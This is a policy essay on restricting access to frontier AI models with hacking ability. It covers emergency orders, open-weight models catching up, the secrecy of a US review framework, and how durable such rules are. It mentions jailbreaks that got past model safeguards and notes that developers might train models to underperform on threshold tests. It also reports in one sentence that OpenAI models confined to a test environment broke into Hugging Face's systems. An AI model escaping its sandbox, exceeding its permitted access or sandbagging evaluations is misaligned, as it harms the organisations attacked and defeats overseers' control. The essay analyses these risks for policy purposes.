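The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had a similar emergency power. When it finds a defect that needs immediate action, it can send owners and operators an emergency airworthiness directive, which takes effect on receipt. The directive specifies the aircraft, the unsafe condition and what operators must do. The FAA doesn't have to ask for public comments first, because US law lets agencies skip that step when they have good cause.

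On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. The next day the FAA issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2024-02-51, which grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. MAX 9s without that panel could keep flying. Airlines could return each grounded aircraft to service once they had inspected it and made any necessary repairs using a method the FAA approved. The FAA settled on the final method on 24 January, 18 days after the directive, which is also how long the export controls lasted.

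So a good procedure does not guarantee a short restriction. But the airlines knew from the first day which aircraft the order covered, why it covered them, and roughly what would end it. Anthropic's customers knew none of this about Fable 5. An order restricting an AI model could fairly easily include the same information, and a stated condition for ending it would complement Rasser's deadlines.

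The comparison fails in two important ways. An inspector can confirm that a panel's bolts are in place, but a tester who fails to jailbreak a model can't be sure that the next person will fail too. An order about a model would therefore need a measurable condition, such as blocking the reported technique in 99% of attempts, and officials would have to accept that meeting it doesn't prove the model safe. Publishing a full description of a jailbreak would also show people how to carry it out, whereas the FAA could describe the loose panel in public without helping anyone to attack an aircraft.

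The biggest difference is in *s*. A grounded aircraft can't lose a panel in flight, so grounding it prevents almost all of the harm from that defect, but an attacker who loses access to one AI model can try another.

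## Do access rules work when similar models can be downloaded?

If attackers move from one hosted model to another, a government can restrict both. It can't restrict an open-weight model this way, because there is no provider to carry out the order. Critics of access rules argue that criminals will download a Chinese model and that a restriction will mostly hurt honest customers of an American model. If they are right, *s* in the decision formula is close to zero.

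This objection assumes that the downloadable model is about as good as the restricted one. Tests of two open-weight models from the Beijing developer Moonshot suggest that the assumption was mostly false in July 2026 and much closer to true by November.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each into an attack. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.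 The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

K3 did better on the 32-step simulated network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview in April. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it initial access.

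These results were preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network still had no active defenders, and it contained a route deliberately built in for the attacker.

The institutes had also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The test therefore compared K3 with versions of the American models that few criminals could get. For someone with an ordinary account, whose requests must pass the provider's classifiers, K3 may already have been the more useful hacking tool in July. The gap in the results matters more for attackers who have a good jailbreak, or who get hold of a trusted partner's access as the forum members did in April.

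### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights on 4 November. The company had removed cyber-related material from the model's training because it did not want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test. The model receives a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to achieve code execution (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and K3 solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot had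 kept the general coding tasks, and much of a model's hacking skill probably comes with its coding skill. If so, developers can't filter out most of the danger without making the model worse at programming.

In December, UK AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful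 attack cost about $42.

Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and these networks also had no human defenders. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 again ran with its safeguards disabled. This time that strengthens the objection, because the open model matched the closed one at its most capable. Anyone with enough computing power can now run a model that attacks these networks about as well as the one Lutnick reserved for approved American organisations in June.

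### How long does a lead last?

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. That lead of just under five months is typical. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag in cyber ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks that test particular skills, and the higher one from simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long plan. In December the institute wrote that the gap had "broadly held". Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gave a similar figure in October.

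The lag in general ability looks shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate the lag.

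Defenders can have a longer lead than these figures suggest, because trusted partners may get a model before the public does. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview in early April, and Epoch AI says Mythos 5 is only modestly better on cyber benchmarks. The partners therefore probably had about seven months before an open equivalent appeared.

Closed competitors caught up much sooner. Within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5's launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most dire warnings, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards and its provider could close accounts, so we can infer little from it about an open model of the same strength.

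Restrictions might also lengthen the lead. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that K3 was poor at writing exploits because developers who copy closed models by distillation can't copy answers that safeguards block. This is plausible for K3, but the jump to 81% on Moonshot's test indicates that a developer can gain much of this skill through its own training.

### What defenders can do with the time

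A restriction that delays attackers by a few months is useful if defenders fix their systems in those months. Each day defenders wait for access leaves them one day fewer to use the model before attackers can download an equivalent. For Mythos 5, that lead was 148 days. Selected American defenders lost two weeks of it, nearly a tenth, to the June cut-off, and everyone else lost more.

The case for giving defenders access first is that they adapt more slowly than attackers. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI describes the lag between frontier models and downloadable ones as time for defenders to prepare. The early results of Project Glasswing are the best evidence that defenders can use that time.

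However, publishing a repair can help attackers before users receive it. Developers of open-source software such as Firefox often publish the corrected code before they send out the update. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such corrections to the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. If defenders use their head start to publish thousands of repairs, they need to deliver the updates within days.

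Defenders may lack the staff to make repairs. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that people in the industry called "Black October", and cites a report that it strained the teams who respond to cyberattacks. Lambert thinks the strain may show the system working, as more people join the effort to patch the internet. It also means that by the autumn some defenders needed more help fixing flaws than finding them.

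### Can restriction make people less safe?

Some defenders will never be on a list of trusted partners. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. An open model also can't become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did.

In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

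Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more broadly that if governments restrict models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can monitor misuse. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled chips and a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools.

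These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased the total risk. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot is a different problem from a criminal who can't get Mythos 5. Gomes's argument is stronger for ordinary users and small defenders, who are likely to choose another model if they lose a good one. That is a good reason to give them easy, monitored access alongside a restriction, but a weaker reason to publish a dangerous model's weights, because attackers would get the model at the same time.

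Moonshot's stated policy offers a compromise between the two positions. The company says K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every open release followed such a delay, and defenders had good access to the closed models in the meantime, defenders would get a head start and later the benefits of an open model. But three months may be too short, and outsiders can't check Moonshot's claim because it rests on a private test.

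### Should the American review cover open models?

The American review of new models apparently exempts open-source and open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the unpublished framework. The review would concentrate on the top products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

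There are reasonable arguments for exempting open models. They were less capable than the best closed models when officials drew up the framework, as the K3 assessment had just confirmed. The strongest open models came from China, where developers have no obvious reason to join a voluntary American scheme. A review would therefore apply mainly to American developers of open models and might help their Chinese competitors, an outcome the administration particularly wants to avoid.

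The main argument against exempting open models is that a review before release is more valuable for them than for hosted models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies if testers miss something. Weak models don't need the exemption, because the executive order covers only models above a threshold of cyber capability. The exemption therefore affects only open models above that threshold, which the government should want to test.

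Such a model may soon come from an American company. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier and had about the same general ability as Claude Fable 5, which the government had restricted in June. Raschka's index does not measure how well Ergo can hack, and Amazon may have consulted officials before the release. But if the reported exemption still applies, the framework did not call for such consultation. A better rule would use the same capability threshold for open and closed models, and give trusted partners hosted access to a powerful open model before its developer publishes the weights. This would not stop a Chinese release, but it would give defenders time to prepare for American ones.

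### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict software that people could get elsewhere. In the early 1990s, its export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally sell mass-market software abroad only with weak keys, often 40 bits long, so Netscape made a weaker version of its browser for foreigners. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using idle time on his institute's computers.

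Foreign companies meanwhile sold strong encryption. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, but many programs still accepted the weak export keys in 2015. That year, researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers and websites to use these keys, an attack they named FREAK.

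This history supports the objection to access rules, but a short restriction is more useful for large models than for encryption. A good programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, whereas a frontier model needs enormous data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Far fewer foreign developers can therefore supply a substitute. Even a published model is hard to run at full size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, so most users will rent servers from a company that could, in principle, notice an attack.

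Encryption mainly protects its users, so the controls of the 1990s left foreign customers with weaker protection, while American intelligence agencies benefited from the delay. Delaying access to a model that finds software flaws, however, gives defenders time to repair them before attackers can exploit them. Once an equally capable open model is available, most of that benefit is gone, and keeping the restriction would repeat the mistake made with encryption.

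## How much of the rules and the reasons can be made public?

US agencies finished their framework for reviewing frontier models by their 1 August 2026 deadline, but the White House has not made it public. Some secrecy is sensible, because details of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. But a government can publish a rule without publishing the evidence it applies the rule to, and it may be able to release that evidence safely two months later.

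### The withheld framework

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 mentions classification in only one place. Agencies must use a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' cyber capabilities, and must determine the threshold for a covered model. The clause on the framework, which covers the 30 days of government access and the choice of trusted partners, calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms only for the government's access to the models. As Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out, the clause also doesn't require the government to publish the framework.

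In August an unnamed White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified, but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark appears in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the non-profit's lawsuit to obtain the document. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons. Yet officials had also told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

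Officials went through the document with invited companies on 4 August. Accounts differ on who had seen it before then. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies had yet to see any details. Some smaller companies attended the meeting, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), but *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

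People at the briefings have said that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. But officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). If that is right, publishing the text would settle less than its critics hope, although it would show everyone how much officials had left undefined.

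*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) reprints the nine questions that five Democratic senators sent to the administration on 3 August. The senators asked about the criteria for restrictions, which officials make the decisions, what legal powers they rely on, and how a company can submit technical evidence or appeal. They also asked how the administration keeps a record when it informally tells a developer to change a model and mentions export controls as the alternative. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

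On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", while accepting that the government may need to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). The signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less regulation, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more. Their agreement that people should be able to read the framework is fairly persuasive because they disagree about how strict the review should be.

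Protect Democracy had sued a week earlier under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. The government sent it 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) qualified the headline *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with the words "very partly". On 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). No court appears to have ruled on the refusal, and the framework was apparently still unpublished in early December.

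*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), from a little-known news site, describes in detail the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it on three grounds: national security, a law protecting shared cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice. The national-security exemption applies to classified records, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later, which US rules allow under certain conditions, or it may contain parts of the secret benchmarking process.

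This index lists 28 records, nearly all emails, in which the government told AI developers which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a model. They date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners more than a month before the framework existed, which supports the press accounts of that launch over OpenAI's milder description. The only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order from May.

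### Five things a government can disclose

A government can separately disclose five parts of an access rule: the criteria, the threshold, the evidence, the decision with its reasons, and the list of those given access. A criterion might be whether a model can break into a defended network without human help. The matching threshold might be success in three out of ten attempts on a particular simulated network.

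The criteria are the easiest part to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that officials consider how much a model adds to existing tools. OpenAI already publishes its definition of a Critical cyber capability, and Anthropic has published its draft scale for jailbreaks. Keeping the government's criteria secret puts some companies at a disadvantage. Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the coalition's complaint that the largest developers know the rules and everyone else does not. A small company could spend months building a model without knowing whether officials will want to examine it.

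Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the review to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison works for the criteria but less well for the threshold, because a bank can't use a published capital requirement to attack anyone.

There are two good reasons to keep part of the threshold secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them to avoid review, or could do so by accident if the questions leaked onto the internet. And a test built by the NSA might reveal which attacks the agency considers possible, or which American systems it thinks are weak. Both reasons apply mainly to the test questions. A government could keep those classified and still publish an approximate threshold based on a public test, such as completing the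 AI Security Institute's 32-step attack. Developers could then plan, and outsiders could ask why officials had reviewed one company's model but not a rival's similar one.

Secrecy is most justified for the evidence, which may include a jailbreak that has not been blocked or a software flaw that has not been fixed. A report that a foreign spy agency had tried to use a model might also reveal how American intelligence found out. In a case about surveillance records, summarised in the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a federal court asked whether disclosure would "improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources, or methods". The same test is useful for AI evidence. Publishing an intercepted message would reveal such information, but publishing a comparison of several public models on known software flaws usually would not.

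Much of this evidence becomes safe to publish quite soon. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it described the Amazon jailbreak and its own comparison tests but left out the prompts. The government could have published its reasons at the same time, also without the prompts.

Users notice within minutes when a popular model is withdrawn, so the decision can't stay secret. Hiding the reasons then protects little except the evidence behind them, and it stops the developer and its customers from contesting a mistake. Officials can fairly argue for waiting a few hours, until the restriction takes effect, because a public explanation tells attackers which model to try. Informal requests are more worrying, because the public sees nothing when a developer quietly delays a launch. The senators' question about informal demands was therefore one of their most important.

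Using export controls makes this problem worse. FOIA Advisor, a site that follows information-law cases, describes a ruling that let the government withhold records under the confidentiality provision of the Export Control Reform Act. Congress wrote that provision mainly to protect companies that apply for licences. When officials use the same law to restrict a model that hundreds of millions of people use, the provision can also shield the government from questions. The Commerce Secretary can still release such information if doing so is in the national interest.

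There are two arguments for keeping the list of those given access secret. The first, which the government makes in the lawsuit, is that it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. The second is that criminals could use the list to choose which hospital's account to steal to reach a version of Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, or might first attack hospitals that lack access. Still, Anthropic named eleven of its partners in April, so secrecy can't be essential for every organisation.

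Publication matters here because favouritism is easy to hide in a list. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has a history of playing companies off against each other. Outsiders cannot check whether it has done so with early access. Allies have a more practical concern, because outsiders also don't know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. Publishing the answer would not identify any hospital.

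### Ways to disclose part of the truth

The senators proposed the simplest compromise, a public document with a classified annex. The document would contain the criteria, deadlines and routes of appeal, and the annex would contain the test questions and intelligence. This works only if officials are strict about what goes in the annex, because a public document that leaves every important question to the annex is nearly as uninformative as a secret one.

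Unclassified written findings do the same for individual decisions. A finding might state, without including the prompts, that testers reproduced a jailbreak, that two other models did not give the same help, and that the restriction will end when the developer blocks the technique in 99% of attempts. Writing a finding also forces officials to decide what they believe. In June, anonymous officials gave two different reasons for the export controls on consecutive days. That would have been harder to do in a signed document.

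Delayed release suits evidence that will stop being dangerous to publish. The delay should end when a specified event occurs, such as the delivery of a software fix, or on a final date if the event hasn't occurred by then. Without a final date, a developer or agency could postpone publication indefinitely by leaving the fix unfinished. Cryptographic hashes, like those Anthropic published in April, would let readers detect any changes made to the evidence during the delay.

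Judges can read records that are withheld from the public. In freedom-of-information cases, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a court decides afresh whether an agency may withhold a record, reads the exemptions narrowly, and requires the agency to justify withholding it. This review can catch careless refusals. In a case filed in 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that 19 documents the CIA had withheld in full were already public. But the judge didn't rule until September 2024, when any AI model from 2020 would have been obsolete. Ordinary freedom-of-information lawsuits are too slow to correct an 18-day restriction, so a law on access rules would need a faster procedure that lets a judge read the annex within days.

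Members of Congress with the right clearances could also read the annex, and they could compare many decisions, while a judge sees only one. They can't tell voters what they read, but they can change the law or the agency's budget. The coalition argues that members need to see the framework while they are writing legislation on the same subject.

Publishing only counts reveals the least. Since 2015, American law has let technology companies report, in broad ranges, how many secret national-security demands they receive. A similar report on AI might give the number of models reviewed, informal requests to delay, emergency orders and appeals. Counts don't protect secrets well when there are only a few large developers, because a report of one order in June would identify Anthropic as the recipient. Counts are most useful for informal requests. If the government reported five requests to delay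 a launch and the press knew of only one, reporters and legislators would know to ask about the other four.

### An imagined restriction

Suppose a hospital group reports that a jailbreak makes a hosted model write working attacks on the group's appointment software. Within three days testers reproduce the attack and find that no other public model offers the same help. The agency orders the developer to block such requests from everyone except 40 verified defenders. On day 12 the developer's new classifier passes the agency's test and the order ends. By day 60 the hospitals have installed a repair. The table shows what each audience could learn if the government combined the methods above.

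| Audience | Day 3 | Day 12 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The prompts, the full test results and how to appeal | The results for its new classifier | The file the agency plans to publish |
| Users and the public | Which requests the developer must block, under which criterion, and what will end the order | That the classifier passed, and how many harmless requests it blocks | The prompts, the name of the software, and the number of defenders by sector |
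| Rival developers | The public finding and a private request to test their own models | Whether the technique worked on similar models | Enough detail to repeat the tests |
| A judge and congressional committees | The whole file, including any intelligence | Any objections from the developer | Reasons for anything still secret |
| Allied testing institutes | The public finding, and the prompts if an agreement allows it | The results for the new classifier | Enough detail to repeat the tests |

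Attackers can learn from the notice on day 3 that a jailbreak exists and roughly what it does. The agency reduces this risk by waiting until the block is in place and by leaving out the name of the software. But because of the notice, a clinic that loses a function knows why and for how long, and the developer can challenge the finding while the order still matters.

Favouritism takes longer to detect. A rival could check on day 60 whether its own model had been just as vulnerable, and complain if the agency had ignored that. Numbers by sector would show whether the 40 defenders were mostly hospitals or banks, but not whether they were all allies of the administration. Somebody outside the agency has to see the names to check that. The committees could see them from the start, and the agency could publish them after a year unless a defender gave a specific security reason against it.

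### What independent evaluators may publish

Evaluators from outside government could supply some of the missing evidence, if their contracts let them publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

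OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Both arrangements are much better than relying on a developer's summary. In June the public heard CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. An embedded evaluator could have published its own opinion, with the company's redactions marked. The weak point in OpenAI's terms is their scope, since an evaluator asked to study one risk may have little to report about another. Evaluators also depend on the company for future access, which could make them cautious even if the company has no veto.

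Neither company can let an evaluator publish government secrets. METR could report that a model was good at hacking, but not whether it crossed a classified threshold. It would also have no special knowledge of why officials had approved one customer and rejected another. The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking, which would help more with those questions.

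### What state laws make developers publish

American states require more disclosure than the federal government does, but their laws apply to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played in them.

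Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are not open to the public, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

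The California law would have revealed little about the dispute over Fable 5. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the Amazon report was about a model helping a human. Most of the incidents the law defines also involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that state laws don't cover what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that the final federal framework has no process for public incident reporting either. The EU requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

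California's rule on redactions is worth copying at the federal level. A developer may remove trade secrets, or details whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The White House could publish its seven-page framework on the same terms.

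## What would make access rules last?

If the White House published its framework, developers would know which models the government wants to review now, but not which it will want to review next year. A precise threshold can go out of date within a year, as one based on the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises would have.

Access rules can be stable in content, so that the same kinds of model stay under the same duties from year to year. They can also be stable in procedure, so that any changes to the duties are made by the same body, on a known timetable and using a known kind of evidence. Frontier AI models change too fast for fixed content to be a good goal, but a fixed procedure is realistic and gives developers much of what they need for planning. Even if they can't know what the threshold will be in two years, they can know when officials will next reconsider it and how to object.

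American air-pollution law has worked this way for decades. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. The agency set the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, then used the same review process to lower it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. It often finishes its reviews late, sometimes only after a lawsuit, so a review date has little effect unless somebody can enforce it.

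### Planned adaptation, sunset clauses and standards

In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for regulatory programmes that revise their rules when knowledge changes and also take steps to produce that knowledge. An access rule could do this with review dates and triggers set in advance. For example, a law could require officials to justify a restriction again within 30 days of an open-weight model matching the restricted one. Independent testers would need funding to keep comparing the models, or the trigger would never operate.

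A sunset clause goes further and ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless legislators renew it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one in a House draft from June, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. An expiry date is meant to force Congress to look at the law again.

Sunset clauses can backfire, as one did with export controls. The main export-control statute expired in 2001, and Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. In the meantime, presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year, so the expiry gave the executive more freedom. A sunset still suits a restriction on a particular model, which ought to end when nobody can justify it, but it is riskier for the procedure itself. If the procedure lapsed, officials would probably go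 back to sending letters.

Lawmakers must also choose between precise rules and broad standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule makes more sense when many similar cases come up. Only a handful of frontier models come out each year and they differ a lot, which favours a standard. But a standard leaves developers guessing how officials will apply it, as Anthropic found in June. A sensible compromise is to put the standard in a statute and let an agency publish and revise precise thresholds under it.

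### From a letter to a statute

The legal form of a rule affects how long it lasts. The forms a government can adopt most easily are generally also the easiest to undo.

| Form | What it takes to make | What it takes to undo | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | One official's signature | Another letter | The June 2026 export controls, which lasted 18 days |
| Executive order | The president's signature | A later president's signature | President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office |
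| Regulation | Usually a public comment period and written reasons | Usually a new regulation, with reasons that a court can check | The limits on fine particles |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house without the president | Another statute, or a ruling that it is unconstitutional | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |

The ranking has exceptions. Export regulations are easier to change than most because Congress exempted them from the usual public comment and court review. A president can also decline to enforce a statute. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, but in 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it.

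### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest example of an access rule that did not last. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also contained the first American export control on model weights. A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The entry did not cover the use of hosted models.

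The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners of the United States, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could get chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were to get almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier and faced limits on how many chips they could import. Companies based in the top tier could also get controlled weights more easily.

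The rule included a good example of planned adaptation. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the control would have narrowed automatically as open models improved.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Officials said the requirements were burdensome and that the tiers had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

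A change of president was the immediate cause of the rule's end, but the way the rule was made left it unusually easy to drop. The department used an exemption to issue it without prior public comment and asked for views only afterwards. Companies did not yet have to comply, so few had spent money they would lose if the rule was withdrawn. Several governments also had reason to welcome its end. Poland, for instance, was in the middle tier although it shares a single market with Germany. A rule is harder to drop when companies and allies have helped to shape it and have begun to rely on it.

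### The proposals in Congress

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Several would give the government explicit power to restrict a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a long discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill followed seven weeks later, which is fast for Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action after 23 July, when the House sent the bill to two committees. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November.

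Two stronger proposals followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and two House Democrats published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares both proposals with the revised FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

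| Proposal | Power to restrict a model | Who tests models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers | Overrides new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent verifiers | Stronger state laws survive |
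| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verifiers | Stronger state laws survive |
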